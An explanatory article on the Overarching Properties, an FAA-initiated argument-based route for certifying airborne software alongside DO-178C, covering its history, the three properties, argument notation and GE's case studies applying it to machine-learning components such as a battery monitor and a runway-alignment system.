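# The Overarching Properties: an argument-based alternative to the DO-178C objectives for approving aircraft software

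## What was the Overarching Properties initiative, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The Overarching Properties (OPs) are three statements about a product meant for use on an aircraft: its developers specified it properly (Intent), it does what they specified (Correctness), and nothing extra in it does harm (Innocuity). The group that wrote them holds that a product with all three properties merits approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first brought the group together in 2015, and NASA published the finished text in 2019. Makers of airborne software normally seek approval through a document called DO-178C, and the OPs offer them a second route.

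### How airborne software gets approved

An aviation authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which signifies that the design meets the airworthiness requirements. The subassemblies also need approval. To make compliance practical, authorities recognize certain documents as acceptable means of compliance, or methods for showing that a product meets the regulations. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells programming tools to the industry, lists DO-178C for software, DO-254 for complex electronic hardware and DO-160 for environmental conditions. RTCA, an American standards organization, wrote DO-178C jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada all use it as their primary document for approving software in commercial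 aircraft.

DO-178C is dated 2011, but much of it is older. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the series to 1982 and its present scheme to a complete rewrite in 1992. The committee that produced DO-178C between 2005 and 2011 was told to stay compatible with that rewrite wherever it could, so it produced an update. DO-178C received official recognition in 2013.

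Before the main software development begins, a safety assessment identifies the possible failure conditions and grades their severity. That grade determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, and the level determines which DO-178C objectives apply. In the table below, the severity for each level comes from *DesCert* (2022), a research report on designing software for certification, and the number of objectives comes from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

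| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The figure of 71 agrees with researchers' counts for individual processes. Holloway and Graydon's analysis yields seven objectives for planning, six for configuration management and three for liaison with the authority. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, list seven for development and count 43 for verification. Those add up to 66, which leaves five for quality assurance, the one remaining process.

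An objective is a result that the applicant must show. One is, in substance, that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound when the aircraft descends below a set height. The applicant writes tests for that requirement and runs them on the compiled program. Holloway and Graydon identify the evidence for the objective as the test cases and procedures, the verification results, and the trace data, which link each test to the requirement it checks. DO-178C also suggests activities for reaching each objective, but an applicant may propose others if the authority agrees.

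Each higher level adds objectives. At Level D, the developer must show that the high-level requirements are a sound refinement of the system's requirements and that the program satisfies them. Level C adds low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, and a check that the tests have executed every statement in the source code. At Level B, the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and someone other than the developer must do many of the checks. Level A also requires the stricter modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

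Holloway and Graydon tried to write down DO-178C's implicit argument for its choice of objectives, but mostly they found no reasons given. For example, three objectives support the claim that high-level requirements are good enough at Level D: compliance, accuracy with consistency, and traceability. Neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations says why those three suffice. This matters little for an ordinary program, since decades of safe flying support the practice. But an applicant whose technology cannot meet one of the objectives has to propose a substitute without being told what purpose it must serve.

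### Why a neural network fits badly

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations on stored numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a large set of examples until the outputs are good enough. Dmitriev and colleagues examined how far DO-178C could accommodate a network that is trained during development and then frozen, and found two main obstacles.

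DO-178C calls for traceability, which means links in both directions between the requirements at every level, the source code and the tests. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the lines that implement a requirement and trace any line back to the requirement it serves. Nobody can do this with the weights of a neural network. If a network spots debris on a runway, for example, a reviewer cannot mark any group of weights as the part for debris. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot meet the traceability objectives.

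A developer might try to avoid this by treating the network's weights as a data file that changes a program's behavior without changing its code, as a configuration table does. DO-178C's rules for such files require the developer to verify all the behavior that results from their contents. This is practical for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

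The second obstacle is structural coverage, an objective that a neural network satisfies too easily. In ordinary software, the developer runs the tests written from the requirements and records which parts of the code they never reach. Unreached code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody asked for. A neural network's code has hardly any branches. It multiplies and adds in the same order whatever the input, and the weights determine its particular behavior. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen test input covered 100% of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, makes the same point. A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective in full and learn almost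 nothing about unintended behavior.

Bezzecchi and colleagues identify another difficulty earlier in the process. The usual chain of documents starts with statements of what the system "shall" do, but much of what a network does comes from its training data. They also warn that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on limited avionics hardware, which can introduce small discrepancies.

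At Level D, DO-178C drops the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a neural network can meet the rest. They train the network as part of system design, then give the finished model to the software team as if it were a set of low-level requirements, with ordinary written requirements above it for testing. This helps with an advisory tool whose failure would be minor, but not with a network at Level C or higher, where the low-level objectives apply. That gap remained in mid-2026, when *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

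### From "meta-objectives" to the Overarching Properties

Holloway's lecture slides, *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (2022), list the initiative's motivators: DO-178C and its supplements, the *Explicate '78* research, a 2014 paper by Mike DeWalt and G. F. McCormick on a technology-independent assurance method, and conversations inside the FAA. DeWalt, then the FAA's chief adviser on software, had also encouraged *Explicate '78*. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a 2025 paper by group members Daw and Holloway, says the original aim was to generalize the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems containing both into one small set. Machine learning has since become a main reason for interest in the initiative, although it did not prompt it. By 2021, the literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*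 was describing the properties as an alternative to DO-178C that might suit machine-learning components better.

The work began in December 2015, at a workshop for which the FAA chose the invitees. (Daw and Holloway's paper gives December 2005, which is a misprint. The slides and the fullest history, Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), both give 2015, and the follow-up meetings took place in April and July 2016.) The group first called the new statements "meta-objectives", but dropped the name because it encouraged people to think of them as being like DO-178C objectives. Holloway warns twice that this comparison is misleading.

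The public first saw the three properties at an FAA workshop on streamlining assurance, held in Richardson, Texas, on 13–15 September 2016. Attendees heard talks and joined discussion sessions, but their handout contained only the text of the properties, with no explanation. Holloway described reactions ranging from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". Patmos' *Overarching Properties*, a page by the consulting firm of one participant, Tammy Reeve, reports confusion and concern about training, consistency, oversight, whether other countries' authorities would accept the method, and whether it would save any money. Enough of the reactions were favorable for the group to continue, knowing that several more years of work lay ahead.

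In early 2017 it became the Overarching Properties Working Group. Some of the original members left and others joined. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying and failing to develop criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, then turned to explicit arguments. It settled the final text at a meeting in April 2019, and NASA published it that July. The changes from the 2016 version were mostly subtle or editorial.

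Developing a way to argue that a product has the properties took longer. NASA's series on the subject added a notation for writing arguments in 2020 and two primers, one on argument and one on assessing arguments, in 2021. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) brings these together in a guide to building and checking such arguments. It was published on 31 January 2022, more than six years after the first workshop.

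### Who took part

The FAA sponsored the first workshop and funded part of NASA's work through agreements between the two agencies, but the Working Group's members came largely from industry. Holloway's 2019 document lists 21 contributors from the group besides himself. Barbara Lingberg and George Romanski were at the FAA, one contributor was at NASA, and another was at Brazil's civil aviation authority. The other 17 worked for companies, including Boeing, Airbus, Rolls-Royce, Pratt & Whitney, Honeywell and Garmin, as well as software-tool firms and consultancies.

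EASA and Transport Canada do not appear on that list, although accounts of the initiative sometimes describe it as a joint project of the two authorities and the FAA. The acknowledgments in Wasson and Holloway's guide name 41 people, covering the years to 2021, but give no affiliations. Seventeen of them also appear in the 2019 list, so their employers at that time are known. An eighteenth, Srini Mandalapu, managed the research program for the FAA. The remaining 23 may include staff of EASA or Transport Canada. The acknowledgments also do not record what any of the 28 people named only as participants did.

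Airbus and Rolls-Royce had people in the group, and some members also belonged to RESSAC, a European research project that ran case studies on the properties. This participation by companies and researchers does not show that a European regulator backed the initiative. In the only contemporary report on foreign regulators, Patmos wrote that, as of November 2017, numerous authorities outside the United States, which it does not name, had reservations about how, or whether, they could recognize the method. On this evidence, it is safer to call the initiative an FAA project with international membership than a joint undertaking of three authorities.

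### A supplement to DO-178C

The intent in 2019 was to add a more abstract, less prescriptive path alongside DO-178C, which companies could keep using if they were content with it. Many people in the industry understandably thought the properties were a replacement, since even the Patmos page, written from inside the effort, suggested that they might replace DO-178C and its sister documents or at least make them much more flexible. Holloway flatly rejects the idea that they are a replacement ("Not true at all"). Wasson and Holloway repeat in 2022 that the properties do not replace such standards, and say that they state the ultimate goals any demonstration of assurance should reach.

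DO-178C sets the objectives, and the applicant and the authority negotiate only the activities that will meet them. Under the Overarching Properties, as Daw and Holloway explain, the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives. This adds work where good objectives already exist, but it gives applicants a way to seek approval for technologies such as machine learning, for which the industry has not yet agreed on objectives.

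The two paths can also overlap. One condition attached to the properties is that the applicant define and follow a process for ensuring them. Holloway suggests that a company trying the approach for the first time name an existing guidance document as that process, and DO-178C would qualify. His 2022 slides add that an applicant may use the properties for some parts of a system and something else for the rest. On that reading, a manufacturer could take its conventional software through DO-178C as before and argue from the properties only for the neural network, if the authority agreed. Holloway states that his 2019 text is not official guidance, so it does not guarantee that agreement.

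## What do the three properties require, and how would an applicant argue them?

The full text of the Overarching Properties fits on a single page and contains three property statements, eight definitions, six requisites, two assumptions and eight constraints. The statements and definitions establish what the properties mean, and the rest governs how an applicant may show that a product has them. The labels Intent, Correctness and Innocuity are only for reference, and Holloway notes that renaming the properties would not change their meaning.

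### What each property means

A product has Intent if "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior." The desired behavior is everything the stakeholders need the product to do and not to do. It always includes what the regulations and the safety assessment require. The defined intended behavior is the written record of the desired behavior, typically a set of requirements.

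The Working Group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" in the statements because research had shown that people tend to ignore a new definition of a word they think they already know.

Correctness means that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior", and that this holds "under foreseeable operating conditions". The implementation is the software, hardware or combination of the two for which the applicant seeks approval. Foreseeable operating conditions are all known normal and abnormal conditions, both outside and inside the product. Holloway warns developers against dismissing a situation just because it seems extremely improbable, and against trying to cover everything anyone can imagine. He considers underestimating the conditions the greater danger, so the definition says "all known" without a qualifier such as "reasonably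 expected".

Under Innocuity, any part of the implementation "that is not required by the defined intended ..." must have "no unacceptable impact", meaning it must not compromise the safety assessment.

A simple product can have any two of these properties and lack the third. Suppose the stakeholders want an alarm to sound whenever an aircraft descends below 500 feet, except during a landing. If the written requirements omit the exception and the program implements them as written, the product has Correctness and Innocuity but lacks Intent. If the requirements are right but the alarm sounds at 400 feet instead of 500, it lacks Correctness. If the requirements and the alarm are right, but a leftover maintenance routine floods a data link that other systems share, it lacks Innocuity.

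Holloway gives two reasons for allowing extra parts rather than banning them. First, a company may want to reuse an existing component when the new product needs only some of its functions. Second, some requirements, which the industry calls derived requirements, come from design decisions rather than from refining a higher requirement. For example, a developer who puts a processor to sleep to save power must add a requirement for waking it, although no stakeholder asked for either. Developers should record derived requirements and send them to the safety specialists, and Innocuity provides a further check that they cause no harm.

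Machine-learning engineers usually discuss other properties, such as generalization, which means good performance on inputs absent from the training data. Daw and Holloway fit generalization into the three existing properties. How well the product must generalize is a requirement, so it falls under Intent. Tests on new data to show that the product generalizes that well fall under Correctness. The product's safety on inputs beyond the tested range falls under Innocuity. This last placement stretches the 2019 wording, which concerns extra parts of an implementation rather than unexpected inputs.

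### Requisites, assumptions and constraints

Six things must exist before an applicant can show that a product has the properties:

- the defined intended behavior
- a definition of the failure conditions
- a record of the safety assessment
- a record of the foreseeable operating conditions
- the implementation
- DALs based on the severity of the failure conditions

Holloway explains that listing the implementation, which may seem too obvious to include, prevents an applicant from making the whole case without using the actual product.

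The applicant may state two assumptions without justifying them. The first is that the stakeholders know enough to express the desired behavior. Aviation has long inferred competence from success in following its guidelines, and Holloway says the group could turn this assumption into a constraint if it proved wrong. The second is that the properties do not cover performing the safety assessment. An applicant must have the assessment, but does not use the properties to show that the specialists did it well.

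The eight constraints limit what counts as a legitimate demonstration. The last column of the table below summarizes what Wasson and Holloway expect each constraint to mean for the person judging the argument.

| Constraint | What the applicant must do | What it means for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| a. Process | Define a process for ensuring the properties, and follow it | A reference to existing planning methods will usually do |
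| b. Rigor | Match the means of showing Intent to the DAL | Higher levels may call for more confidence, but the details await case studies |
| c. Criteria | Define criteria for the artifacts (the documents and data used as evidence) and show that they meet them | Expect arguments about each artifact and about the whole set |
| d. Configuration management | Control versions of, and changes to, every artifact | A reference to existing methods will usually do, but the arguments need version control too |
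| e. Tiers | Define how to show correctness between levels of decomposition, and do it | Wasson and Holloway decline to guess without case studies |
| f. Environment | Show correctness in the integrated system or a representative environment | Reject evidence from an unrepresentative environment |
| g. Production and upkeep | Establish the data for making consistent copies and keeping them airworthy | Existing processes will probably do |
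| h. Safety coverage | Make the safety assessment address the whole implementation | Reject an argument that rests on a partial assessment |

Although the three properties are short statements, these constraints still require an applicant to plan, control versions and adjust the rigor to the DAL. For constraint c, Holloway suggests that an applicant could judge its test results by whether they satisfy DO-178C's testing objectives. Constraint b mentions only Intent, but Holloway expects the work on the other two properties to match the DAL as well, and offers a rewording of the constraint in case it does not.

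According to Wasson and Holloway, the list was a compromise between members who wanted few constraints or none and members who wanted more, to stay closer to existing practice. Wasson and Holloway themselves think some of the constraints are unnecessary. They would change or preferably eliminate constraint e, and they suggest that g may not belong.

A product needs to have the properties only at the end of development, when the authority considers it for approval. Holloway accepts that an applicant could in theory leave all the tests and discussions until then. In practice, he writes, this would almost certainly delay the project and raise its cost, and an applicant who claims otherwise should not expect approval.

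### Correctness across several tiers

The statement of Correctness mentions only the defined intended behavior and the finished implementation. Developers work through several levels between the two, which Holloway calls tiers. Except for unrealistically simple products, nobody has a trustworthy way to compare the top tier directly with the bottom one. Constraint e addresses this problem.

Holloway's example has five tiers, from the defined intended behavior (tier 0) to the implementation (tier 4). In a software project, tiers 1 to 3 might be high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. The applicant can show that each later tier is correct with respect to the one before it, but must then explain why, for this product, those four results establish that tier 4 is correct with respect to tier 0. The constraint does not require a direct comparison of tiers 4 and 0, and the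 applicant may use a different method at each step.

The explanation at the end matters because small discrepancies can accumulate. Suppose each tier in the altitude alarm may differ from the one above by up to 10 feet. The finished program could then differ by 40 feet from what the stakeholders specified, even though every step passed its own check.

### Are three properties enough?

The approach depends on the claim that a product with all three properties deserves approval. Holloway introduces the idea with a thought experiment about a world like ours, except that it has a perfect oracle named Quinn. If Quinn says that the software for an automated landing system is suitable for an aircraft, an official can approve it without knowing how anyone built it. Now suppose that Quinn will say only whether the product has Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, but promises that three yeses justify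 approval. The official can still approve the product with complete confidence, even without knowing what the three words mean.

If a set of properties is sufficient, the official needs to find out only whether the product has them. But the story cannot show that these particular properties are sufficient, because Quinn promises at the outset that they are. In his 2022 slides, Holloway retells it with properties called Alpha, Beta and Rho, and the reasoning works equally well. In his 2019 document, he calls sufficiency an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated. He also counts the thought experiment as suggestive evidence for it, which seems too generous.

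Holloway also cites the lack of a counterexample as evidence. Since the 2016 public workshop, supporters had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but also has a flaw that should prevent its approval. By July 2019, nobody had done so. He grants that this is not proof, but compares it to the way scientists evaluate most hypotheses.

The comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because the definitions are so broad. The desired behavior includes whatever the regulations and the safety assessment require, so a product with almost any flaw a critic might name would lack one of the properties. A counterexample is easier to find in the assumptions. If the safety specialists overlooked a hazard and no other stakeholder mentioned it, a product could match its requirements, contain nothing extra and still be dangerous. DO-178C has the same weakness, since it also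 takes its DALs from a separate safety assessment.

Holloway adds that nobody has proved the existing approaches sufficient either. They have a long and impressive service record, and he suggests that similar practical success might be enough for the Overarching Properties. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a proof, but it does not help the first applicants, because the Overarching Properties had no comparable record when he wrote.

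Even if the three properties are sufficient for approval, an official has no infallible source to ask whether a product has them. The applicant has to make a convincing case that it does.

### Writing the argument down

The conclusion of an Overarching Properties Related Argument (OPRA) is that a product has one or all of the properties. The premises are statements that the audience already believes, and the reasoning explains why they support the conclusion. Bindings tie the terms in the argument to definitions, documents or other things in the real world. A defeater is a statement that could stop the audience from believing the conclusion.

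Wasson and Holloway write their examples in the Friendly Argument Notation (FAN), which uses a few fixed English phrases instead of diagrams. Holloway (2020) designed it to require less knowledge of computer science than existing notations and to allow counter-arguments. Holloway (2023) revised the notation in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, adding a way to distinguish deductive arguments from others and removing the requirement to state the reasoning explicitly every time.

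*The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 2* (Holloway, 2022) gives an everyday example whose conclusion is that Sam is eligible to run for President of the United States. The reasoning is the list of eligibility requirements in Article II of the Constitution. The premises are that Sam was born in Virginia, is 57, has never lived outside the country and has never been President. Two bindings define "eligible" and point to the text of the Constitution.

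### An argument for a collision-avoidance subsystem

Wasson and Holloway's main example is a hypothetical small unmanned aircraft for work such as pipeline inspection or search and rescue. It is partly autonomous and heavy enough for a mid-air collision to be a serious hazard. Its Maneuver Determination Subsystem (MDSS) decides how to avoid a collision. The developers used machine learning for the MDSS where older designs might have used a lookup table, so conventional requirements-based testing and structural coverage reveal less about it.

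The applicant starts with the conclusion that the MDSS possesses the Overarching Properties. It binds "MDSS" to the development documents that define the subsystem and "Overarching Properties" to the 2019 text. It then splits the conclusion into three, one for each property, and argues each one.

For Intent, the reasoning is the definition of the property, which gives two premises. The first is that the defined intended behavior is correct with respect to the desired behavior, and the second is that it is complete. For Correctness, the premises are that the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behavior, and that the defined intended behavior accounts for the foreseeable operating conditions. Wasson and Holloway note that the applicant could instead write the point about operating conditions as a defeater, so that the argument would hold unless the defined intended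 behavior failed to account for them.

The argument for Innocuity needs three premises. The version below simplifies the wording and puts bound terms in capitals. Its defeater, which is not in the guide's version, reflects Holloway's concern that an applicant might examine extra parts in isolation.

```
Believing
    The MDSS possesses INNOCUITY
is justified by applying
    The definition of INNOCUITY
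to these premises
    The developers have found every part that the DIB does not require
    The developers know what impact those parts have
    That impact is acceptable
with these bindings
    MDSS: the subsystem that the named design documents describe
    INNOCUITY: the property as the 2019 text states it
    DIB: the defined intended behavior of the MDSS
unless
    An extra part does harm by interacting with a required part
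```

Wasson and Holloway found these premises by working backward. To judge whether an impact is acceptable, a reviewer must know what it is, which requires first separating the extra parts from the required ones. For a neural network, that separation is the hard step, because reviewers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. The guide mentions that the RESSAC project proposed a possible way around this step, which is to prove mathematically that the whole implementation is correct with respect to complete, formally specified requirements. The developers would then not need to identify the extra parts separately.

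If the audience does not yet believe a premise, the applicant makes it the conclusion of another argument. The guide does this for the premise that the MDSS implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior. The new argument has three premises: the implementation meets certain criteria, the criteria are acceptable, and the methods for checking them are acceptable. Each premise has its own argument, based on a qualified person's inspection of the verification plan and, for the first premise, the verification report.

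The chain could end there for ordinary software, because engineers and authorities already agree on suitable methods, but for the MDSS, the applicant must also justify the method. Wasson and Holloway sketch an argument that a probabilistic method, P, is fit for verifying the collision-avoidance function. The argument's premises are that P "has property X" and "has property Y". Wasson and Holloway say both properties "must eventually be named" and would come from machine-learning research.

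These placeholders stand where the central technical evidence should go. An applicant can use an OPRA to identify the claim that needs support, but still has to find the evidence. The guide describes some candidate methods, such as running a very large number of modeled trials to show that the behavior stays within set bounds at a defined rate, or proving that the system can never reach certain unsafe states. But Wasson and Holloway acknowledge that in January 2022 the field had few leads on how to show satisfactorily that a system had no unintended behavior.

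### How an assessor judges the argument

The assessor takes one conclusion at a time, with its immediate premises and reasoning, and asks four questions:

1. Is the syntax proper? The argument needs a single conclusion, at least one premise and stated reasoning, with a binding for every unclear term and every outside document.
2. Are the premises acceptable? Each must be relevant and believable. A premise is believable if people in general or experts in the field accept it, if another argument or accepted evidence supports it, if such support will come later in development, or if all the stakeholders accept it as a labeled assumption.
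3. Is the reasoning acceptable? It must be relevant and consistent with current knowledge and with the eight constraints.
4. Is saying "yes" to the conclusion justified? The assessor must know how much confidence the product needs, which may depend on its DAL, and decide whether the argument provides that much.

A reviewer would comment even on the argument about Sam, because the premise that Sam has never been President does not fit the stated reasoning. Article II covers birth, age and residence, but the limit on how often a person can be elected President comes from the Twenty-second Amendment, so the applicant should cite the amendment as well.

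A more serious fault appears in one of the guide's exercises, where an applicant argues that the MDSS is correct because it performed correctly in a simulation, but the developers built the simulation for a different aircraft. The assessor should reject the argument, because constraint f requires the simulation to represent the system in which the MDSS will operate, and this one probably does not.

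After judging each argument separately, the assessor considers them together. If one fails, every argument that used its conclusion as a premise loses that support, and the assessor must judge those arguments again. Another exercise links eight arguments about the MDSS, one of which uses reasoning that violates constraint e. Under the guide's rules, that argument's failure undermines the argument for Correctness and then the argument for the Overarching Properties as a whole, no matter how good the arguments for Intent and Innocuity are.

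The same rules determine how long "property X" can remain a placeholder. Early in a project, an assessor may accept a premise on the understanding that the applicant will support it later. By the time the applicant seeks approval, it must have named the properties and shown that method P has them. Otherwise, it has not justified its verification method, and its argument for Correctness fails.

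## What happened when the approach was tried on machine learning?

The 2019 text of the Overarching Properties does not discuss machine learning, but others have proposed using the properties for it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes them as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, but as an opportunity to establish a more specific set for machine learning. Paramasivam, Kumar and Umesh (2022) were more optimistic in *Overcome Certification Challenges of AI/ML based Airborne Systems Using FAA Overarching Properties*. They considered the existing standards too prescriptive for new technology and thought the properties could simplify certification, with a "safety net" to make an AI system more predictable. Paramasivam and colleagues (2023) made the same case to systems engineers. Slides from NASA (February 2024) listed the properties and safety cases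 as means of certification to investigate for AI.

The properties are attractive for machine learning because they do not specify how developers should build a product, so in principle they apply to a trained network as readily as to handwritten code. An applicant would still have to show that the network has them. Researchers at GE have done the most detailed work on whether this is possible, in an FAA-funded program whose reports carry a notice that they are not FAA policy.

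### A battery monitor at Level D

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) began with a low-risk case, a battery monitor that the GE team designed. The battery is part of a backup supply that keeps the flight data recorder running for 10 minutes when an aircraft loses electrical power. The monitor uses two small neural networks. One estimates the remaining charge, and the monitor orders a recharge when the charge falls to 30%. The other estimates the battery's health, which is its capacity compared with that of a new battery, and the monitor requests maintenance when health falls below 70%. The safety assessment classified a loss of backup power as minor, so the software was DAL D.

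The training and test data came from a NASA laboratory, where researchers had repeatedly charged and discharged four lithium-ion batteries until they lost 30% of their capacity. The GE team trained the health network on three of these batteries and tested it on the fourth. It trained the charge network on one battery and tested it on the other three.

The team then wrote a reusable argument for each property. For Intent, the premises are that the requirements cover the stakeholders' constraints and are verifiable, that the training data contain no malicious or incorrect samples, and that the design handles abnormal inputs. For Correctness, the developers must train the network on the intended data and then verify it on a separate set, the qualification data. A central premise is that the qualification data adequately represent the foreseeable operating conditions. Paul and colleagues acknowledge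 that this may be impossible to guarantee when conditions vary continuously, as temperature does.

For the Level D system, the team dropped two premises, including the one about malicious or incorrect training samples. It reasoned that training data are roughly analogous to low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not require anyone to review at Level D. This reason is weak. The team had included the premise because bad samples can corrupt a network without the final tests revealing it, and that danger does not depend on how DO-178C treats ordinary software. The 2023 report lists the reliance on DO-178C as an area for improvement.

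The team proposed ways to support the remaining premises, mostly document reviews and tests, but did not produce all the evidence. Its argument diagrams mark several goals as incomplete. Daw and Holloway later wrote that the work on the health network established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of limits on how representative the data were.

The power supply had to work from −15°C to 55°C, but the 2023 report describes the laboratory tests as run at room temperature in one passage and at different temperatures in another. The requirements also allow the monitor to receive battery voltages of up to 40 volts, but the laboratory charged its batteries only to 4.2 volts. Daw and Holloway count the outcome in the properties' favor, because trying to argue that the system had them exposed a gap in the assurance. That is a reasonable view of the properties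 as a diagnostic tool, but an applicant with this result would not have a product ready for approval.

### Innocuity without identifiable parts

A direct argument for Innocuity would separate the required parts of the network from the extra ones, which nobody can do with its weights. The GE team therefore argued indirectly:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way in which the network component could fail and cause an unacceptable impact.
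2. The requirements mitigate all of those failures.
3. The component satisfies the requirements, as the argument for Correctness shows.
4. The component therefore cannot cause an unacceptable impact, so no part of it can.

Paul and colleagues compare this to a proof by contradiction and call it an "ad-hoc solution". It avoids the need to identify parts, but the safety specialists must now identify every dangerous failure, and missing one would defeat the argument.

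The third step also makes Innocuity depend on Correctness. This seems to conflict with Daw and Holloway's summary, in which the battery monitor had Innocuity although nobody had fully demonstrated Correctness. One possible explanation is that conventional code outside the network provided the important protections. For example, the monitor must report a failure when it receives a temperature, voltage or current outside the permitted range, and engineers can verify that check without knowing how accurate the network is. But if any of the protections depend on the network's accuracy, the argument as written in 2023 does not establish Innocuity.

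The method changed the design. The argument required the team to look for failures peculiar to neural networks, so the team wrote more derived requirements than it would have for ordinary Level D software. These requirements were meant to keep the networks from making decisions when the inputs fell outside the training data.

### A runway-alignment system at Level A

In 2023, the GE team expected to study an engine monitor next and a vision system last, but its 2024 conference paper still used a Level D case. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that the 2024 paper's arguments sufficiently covered all the safety risks, but that the case was simple and its worst failure was minor. For the third phase, they chose a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

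The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft aligned with the center of the runway after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. It has cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, with an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike those in the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle to the runway. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues considered versions with and without a human who can override the autopilot, and assumed DAL A for both.

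The images came from a public Stanford dataset. Its creators used a flight simulator to move a Cessna 208B along one runway, at Grant County International Airport, and recorded one image per second from a camera on the right wing. They used 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing. Before training, they cropped each image, converted it to grayscale and reduced it to an 8-by-16 grid of values, to keep the network small enough for a mathematical verification tool.

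The table compares the network that the GE study adopted, which was trained on all four lighting conditions in the dataset, with networks trained on a single condition. The error combines the squared errors in position and angle, so it cannot be converted directly into meters from the centerline.

| Test images | Error of the network trained on all conditions | Error of the network trained on that condition alone |
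|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

Paul and colleagues present the combined network as an example of good generalization because it does better at night than the network trained only on night images. But its error at night is four to six times its error in the other conditions. The study's requirements are no help in judging whether that is acceptable, because they require the network to compute the angle but set no limit on the error. The battery monitor's requirements, by contrast, allowed a tolerance of one percentage point for battery health. The test images also show the same simulated runway from the same wing as the training images, so the tests do not measure how the network would perform at another airport, on a real runway or with either of the other two cameras.

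### Moving the protection outside the network

GE's arguments cover only the input filter and the network. For the rest of the system, the team relies on existing standards, such as DO-178C and DO-254. This approach is called hybrid certification, which Daw and others proposed in 2021. Paul and colleagues say it fits the advice in the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap to use existing standards where possible.

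Dividing the system this way creates obligations at the boundaries between its parts. The developers must process camera images identically during training, qualification and flight, or the qualification results may not hold in service. That processing needs its own verification because it happens before the images reach the network component. An adequate standard must also cover the integration of the separately approved pieces.

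The runway system also required a change to the Innocuity argument. A network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal image that it has not seen before. Engineers expect this and would not ordinarily call it a malfunction, but such an error could steer the aircraft off the runway. Paul and colleagues therefore count any network behavior that can contribute to a dangerous failure as a failure condition, even if the network is working as well as expected.

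The network cannot catch such an error itself, because it has no information beyond its training to check the answer against. The new argument instead allows requirements on downstream equipment to mitigate the failure. To show Innocuity, the applicant must show that suitable downstream requirements exist. Verifying that the equipment meets them is a separate task under hybrid certification.

This design is sensible, since aviation has long used redundancy to contain unreliable components. But it makes Innocuity depend on the flight management system as well as the network component. If the flight management system does not perform its protective role, the argument gives no assurance that the network is harmless.

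### What the disagreement alarm would catch

The study's downstream requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three networks "disagree for 10 consecutive cycles". Paul and colleagues offer this requirement as a simple illustration and do not test it. The analysis below is based on the requirement's wording and goes beyond what the study discusses.

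Suppose the aircraft is 2 meters left of the centerline, and the networks keep giving the same answers for at least 10 cycles.

| Estimates, in meters left of center | Does the alarm sound? |
|---|---|
| 2, 6 and 9 | Yes |
| 2, 2 and 6 | No, if "all three disagree" means that no two match |
| 2, 6 and 6 | No, on the same reading, and a majority vote would choose the wrong answer |
| 6, 6 and 6 | No |

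The rule works best when the networks make unrelated mistakes. Paul and colleagues justify having three networks with the example of a single faulty one, but in that case the flight management system would need a further rule for rejecting the odd estimate. If the rule instead means that the alarm sounds whenever the three do not all agree, it would catch the second and third cases. The rule would not catch three networks that make the same mistake on either reading.

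The three networks could easily err together, because their cameras would all face the same darkness, rain or unusual runway markings. The study does not require the networks to differ in design or training data, so they could share the same weaknesses. Separate cameras protect against a dirty lens on one wing, but less so against a condition that all the networks handle badly. The high error on night images is a reason for concern, although it does not show that three networks would err in the same direction.

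The rule also doesn't specify how far apart two estimates must be to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. Ten cycles would take half a second at 20 cycles per second, but 10 seconds at the dataset's rate of one image per second, which is a long time for an aircraft that has just landed.

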